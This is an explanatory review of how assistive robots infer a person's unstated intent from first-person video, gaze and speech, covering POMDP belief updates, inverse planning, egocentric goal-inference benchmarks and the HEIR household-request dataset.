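# How robots infer a human partner's unstated intent from first-person video and language

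## What the robot has to infer, and how it represents uncertainty

In robotics, intent inference means working out what a person wants from what they say, do and look at. Robots need to do this whenever they work with people, for instance when passing tools to someone assembling furniture or fetching ingredients for someone cooking. People in these situations rarely spell out what they need, so a robot that waits for explicit instructions is not much help.

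*HEIR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of spoken household requests to a two-armed mobile robot, reports a simple example in which a participant asked the robot to "bring me that thing" when a glasses case and a bottle of water stood on the same table. The request fit both objects equally well. Without a record of where the participant was looking, the software that interprets requests could not tell which object the participant meant, and the robot grasped the wrong one. The gaze record resolved the ambiguity. A person's *latent intent* is the goal or request they have in mind, which no sensor on the robot can measure. The right action depends on this intent, but the robot has only indirect evidence of it.

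### Which object, which step, and what for

When a person says "that thing", the robot has to infer which object they mean. It usually also has to infer which step comes next and what the whole task is for. In one office session from HEIR, a participant asked the robot for a stapler, had it hold a roll of tape during cutting, had it put documents into a tray, told it to put the stapler and tape away, and finally sent it back to where it had started. A robot that picks out the right stapler still has to infer that tape comes next and that the participant is (presumably) getting some paperwork in order.

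Research has tended to treat these questions separately. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) notes that work on shared autonomy, where a person and a machine steer the same arm, mostly estimates the person's immediate intent from the last few inputs, while work on shared workspaces mostly predicts the next step. The paper's cooking robot instead tries to infer what the finished dish will be.

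The robot's inferences about a person's goal, current step and needed object constrain each other. In *Learning to Assist* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a robot helped people build a miniature chair whose seat and back take different bolts. The robot has to recognise which part the person is working on before it can hand over the right tool and bolts, so if it gets the step wrong, it also gets the object wrong. These intents also last for different lengths of time. A person may want a particular screwdriver for ten seconds and a finished chair for half an hour, which matters for any method that treats intent as constant.

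### The person's view and the robot's view

Roboticists use "first-person view" for two different things. *Egocentric video* is recorded from the person's own viewpoint, usually with smart glasses. The *robot view* is what the robot's cameras record, which some researchers also call egocentric because it is the robot's own viewpoint.

Zhang and colleagues' participants wore glasses with a camera, a microphone and an eye tracker, and the robot carried two cameras on its head and two on its wrists. *EDITH* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a system that acts on gestures and glances, uses similar glasses. The researchers chose them because the video captures the wearer's gestures and current activity, and the gaze point shows where in the picture the wearer's attention is. Xu and colleagues' robot had one camera on the scene and one on its wrist. The person wore no glasses, so the robot had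 to infer their intent without seeing from their viewpoint.

The glasses video and the robot's view each show things the other doesn't. When the office participant asked the robot to put the stapler and the tape into the white box, both objects were in the participant's hands, out of sight of the robot's cameras. The robot needed the glasses video to work out the request and its own cameras, which showed the white box, to carry it out. Combining the two views is a separate problem, because a gaze point in the glasses video gives neither the distance to an object nor its position in the robot's picture. The software has to match the two pictures by the appearance of the objects and their surroundings.

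### Why the intent stays hidden

Much of the difficulty would remain even with better cameras, because a single action can serve several goals. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) give the example of a line cook sent to fetch two eggs, which is a step toward either a frittata or a soufflé. Ghose and colleagues describe a person who asks for a sweet, healthy breakfast and then fetches oats and fruit. The person could be making oatmeal or a parfait, and even a perfect record of their movements so far would not show which.

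Sometimes the robot can't see the object a person is asking for. In another HEIR trial, the robot was facing away from the furniture when the participant asked for "the doll", and there was one doll on the sofa and another on a floor cabinet. In six repetitions without gaze data, the software chose the doll on the sofa four times and the one on the cabinet twice. With gaze data, it correctly chose the one on the sofa every time.

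Speech alone often doesn't tell the robot exactly what a person wants. Lee and colleagues observe that people rarely give fully specified instructions. With several screwdrivers and metal pieces on the table, they say something like "Pass me that driver and that metal profile" and show which ones they mean by glancing or pointing. This is efficient between people who can see each other's eyes. In other cases, the words are vague because the person's goal is still vague. Someone who wants "a quick Italian dinner" may not have decided on the sauce, in which case there is no exact intent for the robot to infer yet.

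Finally, people act on what they think is true. Suppose a robot has moved the milk from the fridge to the counter while the cook's back was turned. The cook wants milk and walks to the fridge. If the robot interprets that walk using only its own record of where the milk is, the walk looks like evidence that the cook wants something else.

All of these are cases of *partial observability*: current sensor readings do not settle the facts on which the right action depends.

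### The belief and its update

The standard model for acting under this condition is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set it out for researchers in artificial intelligence, drawing on earlier work in operations research. A POMDP consists of

- the possible states of the world and the actions open to the robot;
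- the probability that a given action turns one state into another;
- a reward for each action in each state;
- the observations the robot can make, and the probability of each one given the last action and the state it led to.

For a kitchen robot, the hidden part of the state is the person's goal. Its actions might be fetching the tea, waiting, or asking a question, and the observations are the person's glances, movements and words.

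Kaelbling and colleagues use the example of a robot lost in an office building. If it reacts only to its latest observation, it will do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. It needs some memory of the past, which a POMDP represents as a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible states. The robot's belief is separate from the person's own beliefs, such as what the cook thinks about the milk. A correctly computed belief contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the present state, so the robot can discard old observations. Many learned systems keep stored frames or a compressed summary instead of a belief.

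After an action *a* and an observation *o*, the new belief in a state *s′* is

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum predicts how the state may have changed since the last step. The factor in front of it weighs that prediction against the new observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Now suppose that the goal *g* is the only thing the robot does not know, and that it stays the same. The probability of moving from one goal to another is then zero, the sum shrinks to the old belief b(g), and Bayes' rule remains:

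b′(g) ∝ P(o | g) b(g)

The robot multiplies the old probability of each goal by the probability of the observation under that goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A step-by-step rule like this, which needs only the previous belief and the newest observation, is a *Bayesian filter*. The short form omits the sum, which is needed if the person may change goals. It also omits the robot's own action, which is harmless only if the person is not reacting to the robot.

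Mangin, Roncone and Scassellati (2017), in *How to be Helpful?*, applied a POMDP to furniture assembly with a robot that, by design, could observe neither the progress of the work nor its partner's intent and preferences. It could hold parts, bring them, clear them away, or wait and ask whether the current step was finished. Asking doesn't advance the assembly, but it is useful in a POMDP because it reduces the robot's uncertainty, which improves its later actions. The approach requires somebody to write down the task in advance, including which steps follow each other, which can run in parallel and which are alternatives. That seems feasible for a table kit and much less so for a home kitchen.

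### Inverse planning

The update needs P(o | g), the probability of the observation if the person has goal *g*. *Inverse planning* derives this probability from the general assumption that people tend to choose actions that serve their goals. Estimating it by counting what people do under each goal would take data for every kitchen and every dish. Inverse planning reasons from observed actions back to a goal, the reverse of ordinary planning. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) states that the closer an action is to optimal for the person, the more likely it should be.

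The method began as psychology. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, proposed it as an account of how people understand one another, and their 2009 paper tested it against human judgments. The usual formula for the probability of an action *a* in a state *s* is

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a, g)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′, g))

where Q is the value of the action for the goal, meaning the expected remaining cost of reaching *g* with a minus sign in front. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely and watching them is pointless. At β = 2, an action that is one unit cheaper than its only alternative is about seven times as likely.

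In one of the 2009 experiments, 16 participants watched a dot move through a maze towards one of three marked goals and rated the goals whenever the animation paused. While the dot's path was the shortest route to both A and B, their ratings stayed close together. The ratings separated once the dot had passed the wall and turned. In another version, the wall had a gap in it, but the dot still went around. Participants then rated B lower early on, since anyone heading for B would have taken the shortcut. So an action that a person passes up can also be evidence of their goal. A robot could similarly infer that a cook who walks straight past the coffee probably doesn't want it.

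The formula has known weaknesses. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which multiplies the probabilities of single actions to get the probability of a whole sequence, notes that such a model covers random deviations from the best action but not systematic ones. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, partly addressed this by modelling people who plan a little, act, and plan again. Their method can infer the goal behind a failed attempt or a detour, which matters because a robot should help people whose attempts are failing.

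The cook at the fridge shows a different weakness in the 2009 model, which assumes that the person sees the whole environment and so cannot have false beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) drops this assumption and jointly infers what a person wants, thinks and has seen. Similarly, the formula in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) makes the probability of an action depend on the goal and on what state the person believes the world is in. The hypothesis "wants milk and thinks it is in the fridge" then explains the walk very well. But the robot has many more hypotheses to consider, because it must pair each goal with every state the person might believe to be the case.

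### Tea or coffee

An example with invented numbers illustrates the update. A person is about to make either tea or coffee, and the robot initially assigns each a probability of 0.5.

| Observation | Probability if tea | Probability if coffee | Belief in tea afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a mug | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.500 |
| Looks at the kettle | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.583 |
| Opens the tea drawer | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.875 |

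For the last row, tea gets 0.583 × 0.5 = 0.292 and coffee gets 0.417 × 0.1 = 0.042, so tea has 87.5% of the total. Only the ratio between the two probabilities in each row affects the result. The ratios are 1, 1.4 and 5, and their product is 7, which gives odds of seven to one for tea, or a probability of 0.875. The mug's ratio is 1, so even recognising it perfectly would not help the robot infer the drink.

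Multiplying the rows like this assumes that the observations are independent given the goal. Video easily violates this assumption. At 30 frames per second, a glance at the kettle that lasts a third of a second fills ten frames. A robot that counted each frame as a new observation would multiply the odds by 1.4 ten times, raising its belief in tea from 0.5 to 0.97 from one glance. Counting the glance as a single event avoids this, provided the software can detect where one event ends and the next begins.

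The result also depends on which goals are on the list. If the list contains only tea and coffee, their probabilities will add up to one even when the person is making cocoa. Ghose and colleagues avoid a fixed list by having a large language model (a network trained on vast amounts of text) propose plausible goals and revise them as the person acts and speaks. The model also scores how well each goal fits the evidence. These scores are less rigorous than measured probabilities and may not be *calibrated*. If they were, goals given 80% would turn out to be right about 80% of the time. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis, 2025), a review of robots that work in physical contact with people, calls for passing calibrated uncertainty to the part of the robot that controls its movements.

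The reason is that a probability of 0.875 may or may not be high enough to act on. Suppose fetching the right drink saves the person 10 seconds and fetching the wrong one wastes 40. After the tea drawer, fetching tea saves an average of 0.875 × 10 − 0.125 × 40, or about 4 seconds. After the kettle alone, it would have wasted about 11. Tea was the best guess both times, so a robot that stored only its best guess could not have distinguished the two situations.

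### The networks that do the work

The robots in Lee et al. and Zhang et al. rely on two kinds of large pretrained networks rather than filling in tables like this.

A *vision-language model*, or VLM, takes images or video with text and produces text. In EDITH, the VLM receives a short clip from the glasses, with the gaze point drawn onto each frame and the person's speech added as captions. It returns written instructions, for example to pick up the driver with the red handle and pass it to the human, or nothing if it finds no request. The output is a single interpretation of the situation, with no number such as 0.875 to indicate how likely it is to be right.

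A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, turns images and an instruction into robot movements. Developers usually build one by adding an output for movements to a pretrained VLM and training the result on demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through the task. Xu and colleagues describe what such a network has to do about latent intent, which they write as *z*:

π(a | o, l) = ∫ π(a | o, l, z) p(z | o, l) dz

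Here π is the robot's policy, its rule for choosing movements *a* from the camera images and other readings *o* and the instruction *l*. The term p(z | o, l) is a belief about the person's intent, but the network never computes it as a separate quantity that someone could inspect. The formula also averages over intents without accounting for the consequences of an error. In the tea example, a policy that matched it exactly would go for the coffee about one time in eight, and it would never stop to ask unless the demonstrators had done so. Xu and colleagues also assume that the current observation is informative enough to identify the intent, which is reasonable for a hand held out to receive a tool but not for the mug.

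VLAs commonly predict an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future movements, all at once. The six models that Zhang and colleagues trained for arm movements produce between 24 and 50 commands per chunk. The robot can carry out just part of a chunk before it looks again and predicts a new one, and the number of steps it carries out is the *execution horizon*. In their first experiments, Xu and colleagues had the robot predict 16 steps and carry out 8. The demonstrations ran at ten steps per second, so at that rate the arm moved for about 0.8 seconds at a time without using new observations to correct its estimate of the person's intent.

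## Four tests of reading goals from first-person video

Researchers test VLMs on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions with known answers, to compare them with each other and with people. Four recent benchmarks use egocentric video to test whether models can tell what the camera wearer is trying to do. None of them involves a robot, but they test a step that a robot relying on a VLM needs before it moves, which is turning a short clip into a statement about the wearer's intent.

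### The questions

*EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) tested models on Ego4D, a collection of more than 3,600 hours of everyday first-person recordings. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people want and think. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, a written narration of each five-minute clip and had it pick a moment when the camera wearer moved on to something new. The model read ahead to write the correct answers, which gave the wearer's later goal, next actions and a belief that would explain them. It wrote the wrong answers using only the narration up to that moment. The researchers discarded questions that language models could answer without any information about the clip and checked the rest by hand. This left 351 questions about goals, 334 about beliefs and 354 about next actions.

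In one goal question, the wearer is handling wheat. The last frame alone isn't enough to tell which option is right, but the earlier video suggests that the wearer is collecting and organising wheat bundles, which is intent at the level of a whole task. The belief questions are about what the wearer thinks is true. For example, someone who has already checked a lawn mower's oil tank presumably doesn't believe that the oil is low, but a model that missed the check might choose that answer.

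Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, looked at the requests a person would make to an assistant in smart glasses. Existing recordings don't reveal what the wearer would have asked for, so the researchers wrote 165 scripts, each with a known goal, and had 348 people act them out. Their benchmark, WAGIBench, has 3,477 recordings with a total length of 29 hours. (The NeurIPS abstract by Veerabadran and colleagues gives 363 people and 3,482 recordings.) Each recording comes with four kinds of context:

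- the video from the glasses;
- a transcript of the speech;
- the contents of seven phone apps, such as a calendar and messages, which a language model made up;
- descriptions of earlier recordings of the same person.

One of the goals is to search for how to train a dog to sit. The wrong options are to search for how to take care of a tree, for uplifting videos, or for how to memorise information. Each goal is a single request, which is close to what someone might want from a household robot. But about two thirds of the goals are searches, and none requires moving an object.

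*EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can infer intent in single steps. The researchers cut 32 Ego4D videos into 3,014 steps of at most ten seconds and ended each clip just before the outcome became visible. Without options to choose from, a model has to write what the person is trying to do, why the step matters for the larger procedure, and what the person will do next. For one laundry-room clip, the reference answers are putting cloth into the washing machine, loading the laundry, and picking up another cloth from the basket. A language model scores each answer against the reference from 0 to 100.

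*In the Eye of MLLM* (Peng, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tests whether gaze helps models answer questions about first-person video. Its benchmark, EgoGazeVQA, has 1,757 questions with five options each, based on 913 clips with eye-tracking data. One kitchen question asks what the wearer looked at right after first reading the recipe, and the answer is the toasted sesame oil on the counter. Most of the spatial and temporal questions similarly measure which object has the wearer's attention. The causal questions, such as why the wearer shuffled the cards during a game, are closer to intent. A VLM wrote all the questions and people reviewed them, but the quality is uneven. In one published sample, the answer is that a person used an Allen wrench on an axle nut because a nearby bicycle had distracted them, which reads more like a wrong option.

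The table gives the main scores. For EgoIntent, it uses the 320 steps that both people and models answered.

| Source | What the model has to give | People | Best model | Date of paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Goal, from 3 options | almost 90% | over 80% | March 2025 |
| Li and colleagues | Belief, from 4 options | 70% | a little over 50% | March 2025 |
| Li and colleagues | Next actions, from 4 options | 77% | a little over 50% | March 2025 |
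| Veerabadran and colleagues | Request, from 4 similar options | 93% | 84% | October 2025 |
| Pan and colleagues | Current step, in words | 78.3 | 59.7 | 2026 |
| Pan and colleagues | Reason for the step, in words | 73.1 | 56.2 | 2026 |
| Pan and colleagues | Next step, in words | 60.8 | 45.5 | 2026 |
| Peng and colleagues | Object, order or reason, from 5 options, with gaze | 83.8% | 66.3% | September 2025 |

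These scores may not hold for newer models. The best results in the three papers from 2025 come from models such as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL, and there seem to be no public scores for current models on those benchmarks. Stanford AIMS Lab's page of question-by-question *WAGIBench* results covers eight models, the same number as the original paper. EgoIntent does include models from 2026, but three of its four commercial models are called Turbo, Flash or Lite, names that companies usually give to their faster and cheaper versions. The table therefore doesn't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do. Comparisons within one benchmark, such as between scores for goals and for next actions, seem more likely to hold for newer models than the scores themselves, though nobody has checked.

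### Why a broad goal is easier to name than the next step

All 15 models that Pan and colleagues tested scored lowest on the next step. Li and colleagues' models did much better on goals than on next actions. People showed the same pattern in both studies, so at least part of the difficulty must come from the task.

One reason is that evidence for a goal builds up over time. Li and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo the right format for writing questions with an example about a person who wants to sew a piece of cloth. The person believes the thread is too thick for the needle's eye, so they pick up scissors, trim the thread and pass it through the needle. Almost any frame showing cloth, needle and thread supports the sewing goal. To predict that the person will pick up scissors, a model would have to detect that the thread isn't going through, which may be visible for only a second or two.

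Another reason is that one goal allows several next steps. If *n* is the next step, *g* the goal and *o* the video so far, then

P(n | o) = Σ_g P(n | g, o) P(g | o)

Suppose a model is certain that the person in the laundry room is loading the machine. Besides picking up another cloth, the annotators of that clip listed three plausible next steps, which were pushing the clothes further into the drum, adding detergent and closing the door. If we invent probabilities of 0.5 for picking up another cloth and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 for the others, the best possible guess is right 50% of the time. If the model is only 80% sure of the goal, and the other goals would lead to different steps, the guess is right 40% of the time. Uncertainty about the next step therefore includes uncertainty about the goal as well as about which step the person will choose.

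Pan and colleagues measured how much of this uncertainty people notice. Their three human participants saw more than one reasonable next step in 32.8% of the clips, and judged that another 29.1% could not be predicted reliably from what was visible. A second automatic judge, which was given the video but not the reference answer, rated whether the models' predictions were feasible. On the full benchmark, the leading model, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo, scored 76.8 for feasibility and 43.8 for agreement with what the person did. The gap is only approximate because the two scores come from different judges, but many of the "wrong" predictions were probably sensible. A robot that acts on a sensible but wrong prediction can still be unhelpful, for example by bringing detergent when the person is reaching for the next shirt.

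Some of the gap between goal and action scores in EgoToM comes from how the researchers built the questions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the wrong options for the belief and action questions to fit the wearer's true goal, so knowing the goal does not help to rule them out. The goal questions also have three options rather than four, so random guesses are right more often. The human lead over the models on next actions may also be somewhat inflated because the narrators' timestamps were imprecise. The last frames sometimes show the next action starting, and people may have been better than the models at noticing this.

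EgoIntent gives mixed evidence on whether a step's broader purpose is easier to name than the step itself. On all 3,014 steps, 14 of the 15 models scored higher on why the person was doing something than on what they were trying to do. On the 320 steps that people also answered, the people and both models compared with them did better on what the person was trying to do. Predicting the next step was hardest in both sets.

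Models can also attribute someone else's action to the wearer. *EgoGapBench* (2026) asked models to choose the wearer's action in scenes with several people, and even the strongest commercial models often chose what another visible person was doing. Telling the models not to do this improved their accuracy, but other errors became more common. Glasses worn next to a robot would often film the robot's arms, which might cause similar confusion.

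### What gaze and earlier video add

Peng and colleagues tried three ways of giving a VLM the wearer's gaze data. They wrote the coordinates into the text, drew a red circle on each frame where the wearer was looking, or combined the whole clip's gaze points into a heat map. Their best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored as follows (in percent).

| Gaze data | Spatial | Temporal | Causal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
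| None | 57.1 | 45.2 | 79.3 | 60.5 |
| Coordinates in the text | 60.0 | 50.7 | 84.2 | 65.0 |
| Red circles | 59.7 | 48.1 | 84.1 | 63.9 |
| Heat map | 64.3 | 50.3 | 84.3 | 66.3 |
| People, with gaze points shown | 80.7 | 75.6 | 95.2 | 83.8 |

Gaze helped, but it closed only a quarter of the gap between the model and people. The gaze data also has to be accurate. When the same model estimated where the wearer was looking, instead of using the eye tracker, the average rose by only one point, to 61.5. Even measured gaze was sometimes misleading, because eyes jump quickly between objects, including some unrelated to the task. Gaze also didn't help in clips where the wearer's body moved a lot.

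Another result makes the benefit of gaze data harder to interpret. Peng and colleagues trained a much smaller version of the model on about 500 of their questions and tested it on videos from the other two datasets. Its score rose from 54.0% to 69.5% without gaze data at test time. The large model had scored about 67% on the same two datasets with gaze data. The researchers think the training taught the small model to attend to the relevant objects. It may also have learned what correct answers tend to look like, since one VLM wrote them all from similar instructions. In that case, part of the original deficit had little to do with gaze or intent.

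Gaze seems to be more useful for identifying objects than for predicting actions. *GazeQwen* (2026) describes a method that feeds gaze into the internal states of a VLM instead of drawing it on the video frames. On a different benchmark, the method's accuracy was 16.1 points higher than that of the same underlying model with gaze drawn on the frames. The gain was 20.8 points for telling an object apart from similar ones nearby and 1.7 points for predicting future actions. This makes sense, since a person's gaze can show that they are attending to a kettle but not whether they want to fill it, move it or just check whether it has boiled. These results don't show how much gaze helps a robot, which Zhang and colleagues measured with HEIR.

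To test whether models benefit from seeing how an action unfolds, Pan and colleagues shuffled the video frames for 640 steps and gave them to four models. Only one model did significantly worse with the frames out of order, and three did better with the last frame alone than with the whole clip. Scores fell by 34 to 41 points when the models got only the name of the scene, so they weren't just guessing from the type of room. They seem to have relied mostly on the position of hands and objects in the final image.

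Adding earlier video didn't help either. With 15 seconds of history before the step, all four models scored lower than with the step alone, and three scored significantly lower (by 3.6 to 6.4 points). This is partly because every model got 16 frames regardless of the video's length, so more history meant fewer frames of the current step. Scores fell most, by about 10.5 points, for steps shorter than a second. Pan and colleagues don't conclude that history is useless, since in the wheat question the earlier video identifies the goal. In EgoToM, people also did no better with the last 30 seconds of video than with the last five, and sometimes switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, though there were only four participants, all from inside the company.

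### What multiple-choice answers hide

A multiple-choice question lists the candidates and always includes the right one, whereas a robot has to come up with the candidates itself and may leave out the true one, as with the cocoa.

WAGIBench shows how much this matters, because the researchers also had the models write the goal in their own words. A language model scored each answer as relevant (1), borderline (0.5) or irrelevant (0). In the October 2025 version, GPT-4.1 got 88% of the multiple-choice questions right on the full dataset, but its written goals averaged 0.55. Qwen-3B, a much smaller model, got 72% and 0.25. The two scales differ, so the gap between each pair of scores is only a rough guide. Some written answers were nearly right, such as a search for the rent of a two-bedroom flat when the script called for rents in the area. In another case, the transcript left out the wearer's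 remark that he was looking for his keys, and the model wrote an irrelevant goal.

*Omnia de EgoTempo* (2025) makes a more direct comparison, using the same questions about first-person video with and without answer options. Google's Gemini Flash got 60.9% right with options and 39.1% without them. When it received only the text of the question, it still got 36.2% right with options, compared with 10.0% without them. The options therefore reveal information that should come from the video. Li and colleagues tried to remove this problem by discarding questions that language models could answer without the video.

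The difficulty also depends on the wrong options. When they were unrelated to the right answer, such as a guided meditation or a grocery list next to the search about dog training, people got 97% of the WAGIBench questions right and the best model got 91%. When they were similar to it, the scores were 93% and 84%. Two objects on the same workbench can be harder to tell apart than the options in either set.

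Written answers avoid these problems but need a judge to score them. Veerabadran and colleagues found that their automatic judge agreed with human raters 76.8% of the time when comparing pairs of answers, about as often as the raters agreed with each other (75.2%). In EgoIntent, the judge's scores matched human scores least well for the next step, which may have several acceptable answers and is often what a robot would most need to predict.

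All four benchmarks assume that there is always a goal to infer. WAGIBench also assumes that the wearer starts every interaction, and Veerabadran and colleagues point out that a system that also has to decide when to help would need new data with many more moments when it should do nothing. The scores don't measure confidence either, so a model that gives the right option a probability of 0.4 and picks it gets the same credit as one that gives it a probability of 1.

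Finally, the tests count all mistakes equally. In the tea example, a right guess saves 10 seconds and a wrong one wastes 40. At those values, a robot that is right 84% of the time saves its partner an average of 2 seconds per drink, while one that is right 55% of the time wastes 12.5. The robot would have to be right 80% of the time to break even, and this threshold changes with the task.

Juneja, Lu and colleagues note in *EnactToM* that most benchmarks test whether a model can answer a direct question about what someone believes, but not whether it can act well on that knowledge. They built 300 household tasks in a simulated home, where several agents have private information and limited communication. Recorded video can't test how well a model acts, because the person in the clip does the same thing whatever the model answers. If a robot hands someone the wrong tool, they may stop, correct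 the robot or change their plan, and the robot then has to infer their intent from behaviour it has influenced.

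## HEIR: what the person's view, gaze and past requests add

HEIR, the source of several earlier examples, connects this kind of inference to a robot that has to act on it. Zhang and colleagues built the dataset from 38.56 hours of recordings in which 17 participants made 1,836 spoken requests to a two-armed robot on wheels. Each of the 300 sessions lasts about eight minutes and contains about six requests in a row, so a participant can refer to something from an earlier request.

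### The recordings

The sessions follow 20 scenarios from home life, kitchen work and a home office. Each scenario fixed what the participants would ask for, but they chose their own words. A separate operator used handheld controllers to make the robot carry out each request. The robot also had to drive between places, whereas EDITH works at a table. A request took 3.5 steps on average, each either navigation (driving or turning) or manipulation (moving the arms, grippers or torso).

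Unlike the robot, the operator could see the whole scene, and so could turn straight towards an object behind the robot. A network that learns from these recordings may therefore copy movements that the robot's camera images don't explain. The recordings probably also contain few cases in which the robot misunderstands someone and has to recover.

HEIR's protocol required participants to look towards the relevant objects and places while speaking. People often do this anyway, but they might also ask for the salt while watching a pan. Gaze may therefore be less informative in a real kitchen than in HEIR.

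All sessions took place in one staged room, with small pieces of furniture moved between recordings. Using a single room matters most for the navigation and manipulation models, because Zhang and colleagues trained them on HEIR. They used the intent-inference models without training them on HEIR.

### What counts as a correct intent

Annotators worked out each intent from the speech, the gaze and both views, starting one second before the participant spoke and ending when they stopped. When the office participant asked the robot to put the stapler and the tape into the white box, the annotation contained

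- the two objects to handle, each with a name, a colour, a texture (hard, medium or soft), a current location and a note on whether the robot's cameras showed it;
- the destination, which was the white box, and whether the cameras showed it;
- a written description of the task;
- a plan made up only of the labels "navigation" and "manipulation".

The plan for this request had five steps. The robot had to straighten its torso, drive to the participant, take both objects, drive to the box and put them in.

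Zhang and colleagues score a model's answer in four ways. Suppose a model gets everything about this request right except that it overlooks the tape.

*Slot F1* compares the individual details. The annotation has 11 of them: the number of objects, four details for each object, the number of destinations and the destination's name. The model gives seven details, of which six are right, since it has the number of objects wrong. With *T* correct details, *P* predicted ones and *G* in the annotation, the score is

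F1 = 2T / (P + G) = 12 / 18 ≈ 0.67

(The published scores pool the details of all requests before applying the formula.)

*Location accuracy* is the share of objects whose current location the model gets right, here one of two. *Visibility F1* applies the same formula to objects and destinations, counting each as correct only if both its name and its visibility to the robot are right. The model gets two of three right, so it scores 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.8. *Plan exact match* requires the whole sequence of labels to be right. The model gets a full score because leaving out the tape doesn't change the sequence.

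None of the four scores measures how often a model got the whole intent right. In this example, the robot would leave the tape behind. A model can also earn credit for getting the colour right when it names the wrong object, so a Slot F1 of 77 does not mean the robot would fetch the right thing 77% of the time.

### Adding one input at a time

The main comparison uses Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight VLM, on about 370 requests from 60 test sessions. Its instructions included a list of names for furniture and objects in the dataset, which a robot in an unfamiliar home would not have. The model had no access to earlier requests in this comparison.

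| Input | Slot F1 | Location accuracy | Plan exact match | Visibility F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 59.52 | 20.47 | 30.27 | – |
| Instruction and robot view | 71.22 | 54.86 | 63.51 | 60.33 |
| Person's view added | 74.85 | 71.13 | 72.43 | 57.71 |
| Image centre in place of gaze | 74.91 | 71.39 | 75.14 | 61.61 |
| Measured gaze | 77.18 | 77.69 | 78.11 | 64.09 |

The instruction alone gives a fairly high Slot F1 because people usually name the object, and a model can often guess how many there are and who should get them. People rarely say where the object is, so location accuracy rises most with more visual input. Adding the robot view raises it by 34 points, and then adding the person's view raises it by another 16. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the person's view without the robot view, so these gains depend on the order in which they added the inputs.

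Adding the person's view lowered visibility F1 for all four VLMs in the study, including Gemma. The instructions warned the models that an object in the person's view might not be in the robot's, but they may still have mixed up the two. A robot that wrongly assumes an object is in its view may not search for it. With gaze added, Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B did better than with the robot view alone, but Muse-Glimmer-30B and InternVL3.5-38B did not.

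The row with the image centre is a control. *Digging Deeper into Egocentric Gaze Prediction* (2019) explains that people tend to line up their head and eyes with their hands when they handle something. The middle of the picture is therefore a good guess at where they are looking, whatever the picture shows. If gaze data helped only by drawing the model's attention to the middle, an eye tracker would be unnecessary. To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the measured gaze with the image centre and still told the model that it was getting gaze data.

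The centre barely improved Gemma's location accuracy (71.39, compared with 71.13 without any gaze data), while measured gaze raised it to 77.69. Measured gaze also scored higher than the centre in the other three models, by 1.8 to 9.2 points. For the plan, the centre alone gave Gemma about half the improvement.

Zhang and colleagues ran the full set of inputs twice, with slightly different wording at the top of each request, which provides a check on how much such differences mean. Gemma's location accuracy changed by half a point, but its plan score changed from 78.11 to 76.22, and Muse-Glimmer's plan score changed from 43.78 to 48.38. Gemma's three-point gain in plan score from using measured gaze instead of the centre is therefore weak evidence that measured gaze helps. Its six-point gain in location accuracy is much stronger evidence.

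Other researchers are more pessimistic about gaze. According to *GazeQwen*, current models cannot use it effectively even when it is drawn on the video or described in text. *StreamGaze* (Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) also found that models struggle with raw gaze data. But the questions in *StreamGaze* are about videos averaging almost 14 minutes, and some require a model to follow how the wearer's attention moves between objects or to wait for the right moment to respond. HEIR's models get a few seconds of video in which someone looks at an object and asks for it. Both results fit the earlier finding that gaze helps more with identifying objects than with predicting actions.

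Most camera glasses have no eye tracker, so it would be useful to predict gaze from the video. In *EgoGazeLite*, Stoiber and Lassen (2026) trained a small network to do this and cropped 138 videos around the predicted gaze point. Two VLMs described the activities about as well from these crops as from crops around the measured gaze point. This result may not carry over to requests, because the network's average error was 8.3 degrees, or about 15 centimetres at a distance of one metre. A crop a third as wide as the picture will often still contain the right object, but an error of 15 centimetres could easily move the predicted gaze point from a glasses case to the bottle next to it. HEIR has no test with predicted gaze, which barely helped in Peng and colleagues' benchmark.

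Better intent estimates helped the system plan the robot's steps. Zhang and colleagues had a smaller VLM, trained on HEIR, propose the first step for each request. It got the action, objects and destination right 40% of the time with no intent estimate, 47% with an estimate from the robot's view, and 56% with one that also used the person's view and gaze. With the annotators' intent it reached 65%, so about a third of first steps were wrong even with a perfect estimate.

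### Past requests

"Put it back" is hard to interpret without knowing what "it" is and where it came from. In another comparison, each model received the earlier instructions from the same session, along with either its own earlier answers or the human annotations. This history was text only and didn't show whether the robot had succeeded.

| Model | Slot F1, no history | Own answers | True history | Plan, no history | Own answers | True history |
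|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 76.69 | 77.89 | 81.25 | 76.22 | 81.08 | 82.70 |
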